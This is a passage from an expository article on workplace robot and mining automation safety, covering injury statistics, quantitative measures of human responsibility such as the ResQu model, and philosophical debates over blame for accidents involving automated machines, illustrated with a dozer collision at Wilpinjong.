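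At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the description gave the kind of maintenance, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning sensors or looking for faults.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so trends in them are easier to see. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. The yearly number fell by 51% over the period, and claims from manufacturing fell from 68 to 23. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work.

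Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed to the fall. This is plausible, but they lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate rates, and Ohio's factories employed fewer people at the end of the period than at the start. Most very large employers insure themselves and so don't appear in the data, which is a serious gap because large car plants were among the first to use robots. The period also ends awkwardly in 2020, when factories had to deal with the pandemic.

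Some of the missing manufacturing claims might have been counted in another category. When a temp agency's employee gets hurt in a factory, the claim counts under services, and 98 of the claims were like this. But services claims rose only from six to eight a year, so this can't explain much of the fall.

The "robot-related" category in the Ohio data is also broad. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and in at least 19% the robot had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues classify three quarters of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but their definition seems to cover ordinary welding and material handling. The data do not establish that modern cobots caused most of these injuries, especially since the records begin seven years before Universal Robots sold its first cobot.

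More serious injuries appear in reports that employers must send to the federal safety regulator. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot-related cases from 2015 to 2022. They recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, and measures to prevent amputations after contact. A light curtain that reliably detects a person walking in may not protect someone already reaching into the machine.

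### Robots and injury rates across whole areas

Economists have compared places where industry adopted many robots with places where it adopted few. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used injury data from American workplaces and estimated how exposed each commuting zone, an area in which most people both live and work, was to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers.

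Gihleb and colleagues estimated in an earlier version of their paper that injuries fell by 16% overall and by 28% in manufacturing, with no detectable effect in sectors that used few robots. This pattern supports the idea that robots caused the fall. If areas with more robots had become safer for another reason, such as stricter inspectors, injuries in their shops and offices might have fallen too.

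This is probably the best evidence that factory robots reduce injuries, because it uses injury rates and doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether an injury was robot-related. But it estimates exposure to robots across a whole area, so it doesn't show what happened beside any particular robot. Recorded injuries could also fall because workers who feared for their jobs stopped reporting them.

The effects on health outside the factory were worse. In the United States, areas with more robots had significantly more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems. These figures cover everyone in the area, including people who had lost their jobs or never worked near a robot, so they don't show that sharing a task with a robot harms mental health. Losing work to one seems a likelier explanation.

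In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed the same individuals over time. The same increase in exposure reduced the physical intensity of their jobs by 4% and disability by 5%, with no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life. However, these results don't measure the pace of work, and a worker who no longer lifts parts may have to keep up with a robot that doesn't tire.

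The period a study covers may also affect its findings. Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after industries adopted robots and fell later. Jimblebar's incident rate also rose before it fell. A study that stops after the first year or two could therefore make automation look harmful, and one that starts after the early rise could make it look safer than it was.

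### Fewer people in danger, or better driving?

A machine can make work safer by having fewer accidents or by having them when nobody is there. A simple formula separates the two:

injuries = hours of operation × accidents per hour × chance that someone is in harm's way × chance of injury if so

Suppose a mine's manual trucks hit roadside banks 10 times a year, and one collision in five injures the driver, causing two injuries a year. If driverless trucks hit the banks 15 times a year with nobody nearby, injuries fall to zero even though collisions rise by 50%.

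The injury figures from Jimblebar mostly show the benefit of removing people from the trucks. Someone sitting in a control room can't hurt their back on a rough road, however well or badly the truck drives. Some of this benefit doesn't appear in incident data. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an estimate that automation in underground copper mines reduced exposure to diesel particles by 16 to 20%, which may prevent illness many years later.

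The evidence on driving is mixed. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar stopped failing to give way to each other, but they had more trouble on wet roads. The improvement came largely from the control system's road reservations rather than from better steering or braking, so a mine could get part of this benefit by coordinating its manned trucks better.

Rio Tinto's near misses are a more direct measure of driving safety, because a near miss counts whether or not anyone is in the cab. They would be good evidence if the autonomous and manual sites were otherwise alike. The economists' results can't separate the two benefits, because the average injury rate falls when a robot takes over a factory's most dangerous job, even if the remaining jobs are no safer than before.

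Incidents per truck hour can fall while the risk to people who still work among the trucks, such as water cart drivers, stays the same or rises. Measuring that risk would require counting the hours people spend near the trucks as well as the hours the trucks run.

A mine that is still switching from manual to driverless trucks could make a much fairer comparison than the existing ones. It could fit both kinds with the same sensors and run them on the same roads in the same weather. If software logged every slide, hard stop and close pass, the result would no longer depend on what drivers chose to report or how someone later classified each incident.

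## Measuring how much the human contributes to the outcome

A detailed log can show how often a machine has problems, but a mine or factory may also want to know how much the operator contributed to them. The operator's formal authority doesn't show this, because an operator can have the final say over every action and still nearly always follow the machine's recommendations. Several researchers have therefore tried to quantify causal responsibility.

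*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), from Tel Aviv University, is the most developed attempt to measure the human contribution. It calculates how much of the outcome can't be predicted from the machine alone and credits that part to the person.

### Influence as leftover uncertainty

The model is based on entropy, which measures how hard something is to predict. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because nobody can do better than guess. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is in between, at 0.47 bits. The formula is

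H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one possible result. For the 90% coin, this gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469.

Suppose a machine on a production line recommends "stop" or "go", an operator decides, and an observer tries to guess each decision in advance. If seeing the machine's recommendation lets the observer guess right every time, the operator has added nothing to it. If seeing it doesn't help at all, the decision depends entirely on the operator. Douer and Meyer define the human share as the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

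Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action taken, and Y is the set of machine variables, here only its recommendation. H(Z|Y) is the entropy of the action once Y is known. The human's share ranges from 0 to 1.

If the machine recommends "stop" and "go" equally often, and the operator follows it 90% of the time in both cases, the line also stops and goes equally often, so H(Z) is 1. To an observer who knows the recommendation, the action is as predictable as a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, so the operator's share is 0.47. An operator who follows the machine 99% of the time has a share of only 0.08, even though both operators can overrule the machine at any time.

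These shares differ from the percentage of decisions each operator changes. The first operator overrules the machine in only 10% of cases but gets a share of 47%, because even occasional unexpected overrides make behaviour much harder to predict.

As a machine improves, the human's share of the outcome shrinks, even if the person's skill stays the same. An inspector who thinks a casting looks slightly wrong may have good enough reason to overrule a machine that is often mistaken. But if the machine is nearly always right, a sensible inspector overrules it only when a crack is obvious, so the machine's verdict predicts almost every decision.

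Douer and Meyer calculate how fast the human share falls as the machine becomes better than the person at telling two kinds of item apart. They measure this ability by how different the two kinds look on average, compared with the variation within each kind. The human share is below 20% when the machine's ability is more than twice the person's, and close to 0 when it is more than three times. If the two are equally good, the share is about 40 to 60% when both are accurate and 60 to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little useful information.

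### Students as quality inspectors

People don't always use a machine's advice as well as they could. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) therefore compares the model's predictions with people's actual behaviour in a simulated factory.

In the first experiment, 60 students inspected items shown as bars on a screen. Defective items tended to have longer bars, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how the machine had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the students did an easy version of the task, and the other half did a hard version in which the lengths overlapped more. Each student judged 100 items with a weak machine, which classified 69% of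 items correctly, and 100 with a good one, which classified 87% correctly. The first 50 items with each machine were mainly for practice.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two good machines. One weighted mistakes the same way the students' scoring did. The other was far more cautious, flagging 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones.

The predicted shares in the table are for someone who uses all the information perfectly. For the self-ratings, students answered three questions about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

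| Task and machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, good machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, good machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, good machine (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, good but overcautious machine | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

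Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and the measured shares and self-ratings at 0.94. But these correlations only show that the numbers rise and fall together. The prediction was badly wrong for students with the hard task and a good machine, whose share was 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other when 12% would have been best. They overestimated their own ability, and would have sorted the items more accurately by obeying the light.

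The overcautious machine could tell good items from bad just as well, but it showed a red light for about 80% of the items. Only half of those were defective, so the students had to judge the items themselves. An alarm that goes off too readily can leave most of the decision to the person using it.

The students judged their own contribution fairly well, although their ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. They had an advantage over most operators because the screen showed them after every item whether they were right, whereas an inspector who scraps a good casting may never find out about the mistake.

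### A share of zero at a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor shows that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty. Flushing that tank wastes about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production.

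The tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, and about one in 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that they could correctly tell from memory, 90% of the time, whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is right in 99.8% of cases. In that situation, obeying the alert costs 11 shekels on average, while checking costs nearly 750. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. Under this policy the sensor determines every action, so the operator's share in the outcome is 0.

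The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory. In the story, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk while the shift supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier, was out of the room. Of the five people, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible. The finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's. The supervisor and both managers said the operator should have consulted the absent supervisor.

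A call might well have saved the milk, but nothing distinguished this alert from the thousands of true ones. Even if calling about every alert prevented every such loss, it would save only about 1.3 shekels per call, so the operator's policy seems sensible.

The score of 0 depends on the operator's memory being only 90% reliable. By the same arithmetic, someone whose memory was at least 99.8% reliable should go and check when they remember the tank being full. A person who had filled it half an hour earlier might be that sure. The score therefore applies to an operator with ordinary knowledge, and someone with better knowledge could have made a real contribution.

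### What a high or low share can hide

The score doesn't show whether the operator is helping or doing harm. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin is useless but scores 1, the highest possible share, because the machine's recommendation doesn't help predict the action. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends may be wrecking the production line but scores 0, because the recommendation predicts the action perfectly.

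The measure also gives the machine credit for everything it and the person agree on. If an inspector and a machine each spot every crack independently, the inspector's share is 0, even though the factory could switch off the machine and get the same results. Douer and Meyer call the share the human's "unique" contribution, but a reader could easily mistake it for the total.

The model also handles time poorly. In some arrangements, it gives the human the same share whether the machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless the person objects. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the operator is looking elsewhere, the machine stays idle at level 5 but acts at level 6.

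The model also assumes stable conditions. The human's share has no single value while an operator is still learning or getting tired, so Douer and Meyer recommend measuring it when behaviour has settled. This is easier in a factory than in a mine where rain can change how the trucks behave within an hour.

Even in stable conditions, the human's share is an average, so it can't show who was at fault in one accident. An operator who follows the machine 99% of the time has a low share over the year but may have caused the year's only collision by overruling the machine.

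### Judging a single event

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

Their numerical example also applies to an inspector. Suppose a machine flags a casting as cracked, but the inspector's examination strongly suggests that it is sound. The chance of a crack is 72% based on the machine's evidence alone and 1% based on the inspector's alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the inspector's figure, so the inspector gets 79% of the credit for the information. Passing the casting is the best choice, even if missing a crack is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the casting turns out to be cracked, the inspector had most of the influence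 but made a reasonable decision.

To use these measures, an investigator has to know how strong the inspector's impression was at the time, which a log is unlikely to record. The score for reasonableness also depends on the units used for costs and benefits, because the formula uses exponentials. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the slightly worse option scores 0.78. Multiplying all the costs and benefits by ten, as if counting in dimes instead of dollars, would cut that score to about 0.09.

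An older measure considers how close someone's action came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action alone. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter was decisive, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

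A robot might restart if either the operator or a sensor signals that its cell is empty. If both signals are wrong, correcting only one would not prevent the restart, so the operator and the sensor each score 1/2. If the robot needs both signals to restart, correcting either one would prevent it, so each scores 1. The scores therefore don't always add up to the same total. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) says the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

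In real accidents, this measure often gives too many people the same score. At Wilpinjong, the collision would not have happened if the excavator operator had stayed out of slot 16, or if the trainee had stopped the dozer in time. Both therefore score 1, and so does anyone else who would have prevented the collision by acting differently.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, blame, that accounts for what people knew or should have known. Blame is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to have before acting. In the incident with the two stationary trucks, whoever deactivated the last vehicle has a responsibility of 1 for the trucks' moving, but much less blame if they had no reason to expect it.

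The measure also doesn't account for how many ways a person could have made a difference. Suppose an accident would have been avoided if a controller and either of two technicians had acted differently. All three score 1/2, even though the controller is part of both ways to avoid the accident and each technician is part of only one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* makes this objection and proposes using the Shapley value, which is the average of what a person adds to a group over every possible order of joining. In this example, the controller gets 2/3 and each technician gets 1/6.

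Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that such methods tend to blame whoever contributes more to the work. They instead calculate blame from how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative. If an inspector alone misses 2% of cracks and an inspector working with a machine misses 3%, the decision to introduce the machine has a blameworthiness of 0.01, which they reduce to allow for any savings. The result depends on the alternative, and the same decision would have a blameworthiness of 0 compared with having no inspection at all.

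### Leaving others room to move

For vehicles and robots that move among people, researchers at Delft University of Technology measure how much one party restricts another's movements. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced the idea for movement on a grid, and George, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, extended it to continuous movement. The score is

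(safe options if the first party had moved as expected − safe options left) / safe options if the first party had moved as expected

A safe option is a way for the second party to speed up, slow down or turn without a collision. In one example, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot 10% more options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1.

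Cautious actions don't always score better. In another example, two parties' paths cross, and one restricts the other if it slows down but gives it more room if it speeds up and gets out of the way. A driverless truck that stops in the middle of a junction could restrict other vehicles in the same way.

The score also depends heavily on what counts as the expected move. At Jimblebar, the truck turned across the water cart's path because its assigned route went that way. The truck scores 0 if the expected move was to follow that route, but could score close to 1 if it was to continue straight ahead, as the water cart driver presumably expected. The formula doesn't specify which expectation to use, and the mismatch between them was a large part of what went wrong.

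Scoring each vehicle separately also fails when two vehicles close in on a third from opposite sides. Either would block it alone, so removing one changes nothing, and both score 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by also calculating scores for groups. In a simulation of a robot crossing a path used by seven pedestrians, individual scores showed the robot restricting three of them, while group scores showed it helping to restrict all seven. The simulated pedestrians moved on a grid and didn't adapt to each other, so real crowds may behave differently.

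These scores could help compare routes for mobile robots or pick out close passes in a mine's records for investigation. But they cover only those moving nearby, and not, for example, someone who drew a road wrongly on the map the day before.

### What a designer can learn

Douer and Meyer's original model is more useful for designing equipment than for investigating accidents. Suppose a factory wants an inspector to catch a machine's mistakes. If the inspector sees only the machine's verdict, a sensible inspector will usually follow it, and the inspector's share will be close to 0. The factory shouldn't count that inspector as a second safety check. An inspector who examined the part with a different instrument would have information that the machine doesn't. The model can estimate how much difference this would make before anyone builds the inspection station.

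Once the station is running, a measured share far above the predicted one suggests that inspectors overrule the machine too often, as the students did. The factory also needs to record whether the overrides were right, because two inspectors who each overrule the machine 100 times in 1,000 decisions can have the same share even if one corrects 90 mistakes and the other only 10. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on collaboration between people and AI, argues that records of who contributed what are evidence about accountability but can't settle it.

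The records also have to cover many decisions. An operator who follows the machine 99% of the time overrules it about twice in 200 decisions. One more override would raise the measured share from 0.08 to about 0.11, and one fewer would lower it to about 0.05. A year of ordinary work may not include any emergencies, so a designer who wants to know how much operators contribute in them would probably have to stage them in a simulator.

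## Who deserves blame when control is shared

An inspector who overrules a machine for good reasons can have a large measured influence on a bad outcome and still deserve no blame. On most accounts, people deserve blame for harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. Sharing control with a machine can leave a person with less control and less ability to foresee the outcome. Philosophers disagree about who is then to blame, and some think it may be nobody.

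The Wilpinjong collision is a useful test of their answers. A dozer driving itself hit a manned excavator while the trainee supervising it and two other dozers was dealing with one of the others.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign blame for what machines do. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it has a defect, the manufacturer is. The operating manual separates the two cases by telling the operator what to expect. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

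Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician has too little control to deserve blame, and society bears the loss.

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can point out that nobody commanded it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on information it gathered after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because the machine's behaviour caused the loss but no person had enough control over that behaviour to be fairly blamed.

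Matthias thinks better programming would not close the responsibility gap, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Closer supervision would not always help either, since some machines work too fast for a person to follow or have better information than their supervisor. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the harm without blaming people for things they couldn't control.

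### Can someone always answer for the machine?

One view is that whoever puts an unpredictable machine to work accepts the risk. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives the example of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing it is dangerous can't escape blame by saying they didn't know what it would do.

Matthias partly concedes this. Another of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". For most industrial accidents it seems to be the main point, because most people want to know who decided to run the machine there, with those protections, near those people, rather than who is to blame for the exact path it took.

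Blaming whoever accepted the risk can make blame depend on luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Nyholm discusses, point out that everyone who uses an automated car takes the same risk, though only a few of them hurt anyone. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm suspects that many people would still want to see someone punished, a mismatch the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap. The argument from luck is weaker for mining companies, because they don't all take the same risk. A company that lets people work beside self-driving dozers without collision avoidance takes a bigger risk than one that installs it, even if neither has had an accident.

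Himmelreich (2019) gives a related reply about autonomous weapons. The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether such weapons inflict harm. Himmelreich rejects this assumption and suggests, more generally, that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. A mine manager may never operate the machines but still decides how many run at once and who may enter the area. This responsibility must have some limit, or managers would deserve blame for every mistake below them, including ones that no reasonable manager could have prevented.

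Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that some of the harm machines cause is blameless. Where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable. Kiener (2025) argues that many people are usually responsible, and Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology has created a gap.

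Some of this dispute is about words. If the learning vehicle fell into a hole even though everyone involved had taken reasonable care, Matthias would call this a gap and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it blameless harm, but none of them would blame anyone. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but thinks these gaps need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap implies that it should bother people.

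*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine could spare people the burden of choosing when no option is good. This argument has little bearing on most mining accidents. Nobody at Wilpinjong faced such a choice, and a working tracking device or a short conversation might have prevented the collision.

A company can also try to fill the gap in responsibility by naming, in advance, someone who must answer for the machine. This is fair if that person has the information, authority and time to do the job, but otherwise it only determines who will be blamed.

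### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest operator of an automated system can get most of the blame for an accident over which they had limited control. The operator then protects the technology from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than a third of a reactor's core melted. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to judge the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

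Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found deeper problems with how people ran the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". That description seems to fit the managers better than the operators. The managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

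Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. At one point, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled his back. Neither knew what the other was doing, because the sticks gave no feedback through touch. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

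American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but she argues that they got too much of the blame compared with the designers, managers and regulators who had put them in that position.

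Her most recent case is less clear. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's own software was driving. The next day, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but eventually charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

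The outcome fits Elish's pattern, but police believed the driver had been streaming a television show. If so, the driver had more control than the Air France pilots, because watching the road might have been enough to avoid the crash. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber could have known that when it created the job.

Elish herself offers a counterexample. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians running the machine couldn't have known anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. The accidents also became public slowly, after months of inquiries. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

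A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are singled out for blame, and the evidence from factories and mines is mixed. When a robot killed a man at a South Korean packing plant in 2023, the first reports blamed the robot, and police pointed to human error only later. After the 2014 collision at Jimblebar, the regulator treated an unmarked intersection as a more direct cause than the driver's failure to notice the truck's planned path. But most of the people interviewed at an Israeli cheese factory blamed an operator for obeying an alert, even though obeying it was sensible. Regulators who take months to investigate may be less likely to single out the operator than police, companies or reporters who comment within days, but a long official inquiry can still do so, as the Three Mile Island commission did.

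### An experiment on blame

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame between humans and machines. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

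This partly supports Elish. People will blame a machine when it was clearly the only one at fault, but they tend to blame the human more than the machine when both have failed, as is common in real accidents. The descriptions given to participants made clear who had made a mistake, which is usually less clear to the public. The accidents also involved cars, and people might judge a trained operator in a factory or mine more harshly, or more leniently if the employer seems to be at fault.

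### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to work out what kind of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible, and then to design machines and jobs that give people that control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the idea into a theory that also covers civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

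"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" argues that having a person involved is not enough for meaningful control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is involved, but may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. The paper instead proposes two conditions, both adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

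The first is tracking, which requires that the machine would act differently if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different. For example, researchers found that software for telling wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers on those photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A machine like that does not track what its users care about, even when it performs well.

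Designers can help keep a machine under meaningful human control by changing its surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under such control if it has its own lane. Exclusion zones in mines work the same way, as long as people stay out of them.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the machine must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be the operator. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice, as when a driver too drunk to drive safely is responsible because they chose to drink.

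At least one person must have both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well and the machine need not be one that learns.

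They also think that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check may be responsible for later being unable to avoid a collision. Designers must make the check possible. The operator's duty seems right for an experienced pilot, but a new operator may not know what to check or feel able to refuse the job.

The tracking condition is vague about whether it means the reasons that actually move people or the reasons that ought to. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve this ambiguity. For example, if a mine manager cares only about output, a dozer that never stops for anyone tracks the manager's actual reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a machine can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon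 for an unlawful attack. The commander is then clearly to blame. Their theory is better at showing whether anyone is in a position to take responsibility than at dividing the blame among several people who are.

### Human and machine acting together

Nyholm thinks many worries about responsibility gaps come from picturing the machine as acting alone. An automated car can pursue a goal and follow rules, but people choose the goal and can stop the car or change its software. He therefore treats the person and the machine as collaborators, with the person in charge.

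He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea, and the adult supervises while the child holds the gun and does most of the work. The child is too young to blame, but few people would say that nobody is responsible. The adult is responsible for starting and managing the robbery, despite doing very little of it. In the same way, a person can be responsible for what a machine does under their supervision, even if the machine does nearly all the work.

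The harder problem is deciding which of the people involved is responsible. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. When a self-driving Google car hit a bus, Google admitted that it bore some responsibility. When a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each approach can make sense. If the driver supervises the car and would step in when necessary, the driver is the responsible partner. If the company monitors the car's performance and keeps adjusting it, the company's engineers are better candidates for that role.

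He suggests identifying the responsible person by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. People's roles and rights, such as ownership, matter too. He does not say how to weigh the answers when they point to different people, and he accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether.

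One objection is that a dozer can't collaborate with anyone because it isn't aware of being part of a joint effort, so the operator is simply using a complicated tool. This may be correct, but it changes little in practice, since people are also responsible for how they use tools.

Elish's cases raise a more serious difficulty, which is that a company can call someone a supervisor without giving them a realistic chance to supervise. Nyholm's approach works only if the answers to his questions describe what people could do at the time, not what their job descriptions say.

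### The trainee at Wilpinjong

The dozer that hit the excavator was reversing to programmed coordinates, so the collision didn't involve the kind of learning that worries Matthias. His ordinary rule would make the operator responsible, because the dozer did what it was programmed to do. But he also thinks that operators with less control bear less responsibility, and the trainee, who couldn't see the excavator's position on a screen, was in much the same situation as the technician in the sandstorm. Nobody is to blame for a sandstorm, but people had left the excavator's tracking device broken and the area cameras unset, and resetting the cameras may have been partly the trainee's job.

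Under Nyholm's questions, the people in the control room bear more of the responsibility. The trainee was supervising the dozers, could have stopped them and was better placed than anyone else to watch them. But an experienced operator was supervising the trainee, so by the same reasoning that instructor bears some of the responsibility. The trainee still keeps a share as a responsible adult, unlike the child in the bank robbery, whose responsibility passes entirely to the adult. The question of whose preferences the dozers followed points to the managers who planned the work.

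The theory of meaningful human control gives a more direct reason to blame the managers. The dozers failed the theory's tracking condition because they could not respond to a manned excavator in their path, even though everyone at the mine presumably wanted them to avoid people.

It is less certain whether anyone satisfied the tracing condition. The trainee may not have, since the NSW Resources Regulator found that the mine had trained workers inconsistently in the latest procedures for the dozers. The managers are more likely to have satisfied it. They must have known that the dozers couldn't detect the excavator, because the mine had considered fitting collision avoidance to manned machines and decided against it. They probably also knew that they would have to answer for that decision if something went wrong.

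Elish's theory describes a risk that does not arise in every accident. The trainee, who was at the controls with a poor view of the danger, was an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone, but the official investigators did not single out the trainee. Their list of individual mistakes includes the excavator operator's decision to work toward the dozers and his assumption that they had all moved south. It also includes the supervisors' failure to notice the missing windrow or to make sure that workers had the right training.

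Several things may have helped to spread the blame. Nobody was hurt, and representatives of the workers, the mine and the regulator all sat on the investigation team. The regulator had already found no material breaches of safety law, and the investigation was meant to learn from the accident, not to gather evidence for a prosecution. If the excavator operator had died, the trainee might have been treated much more harshly.

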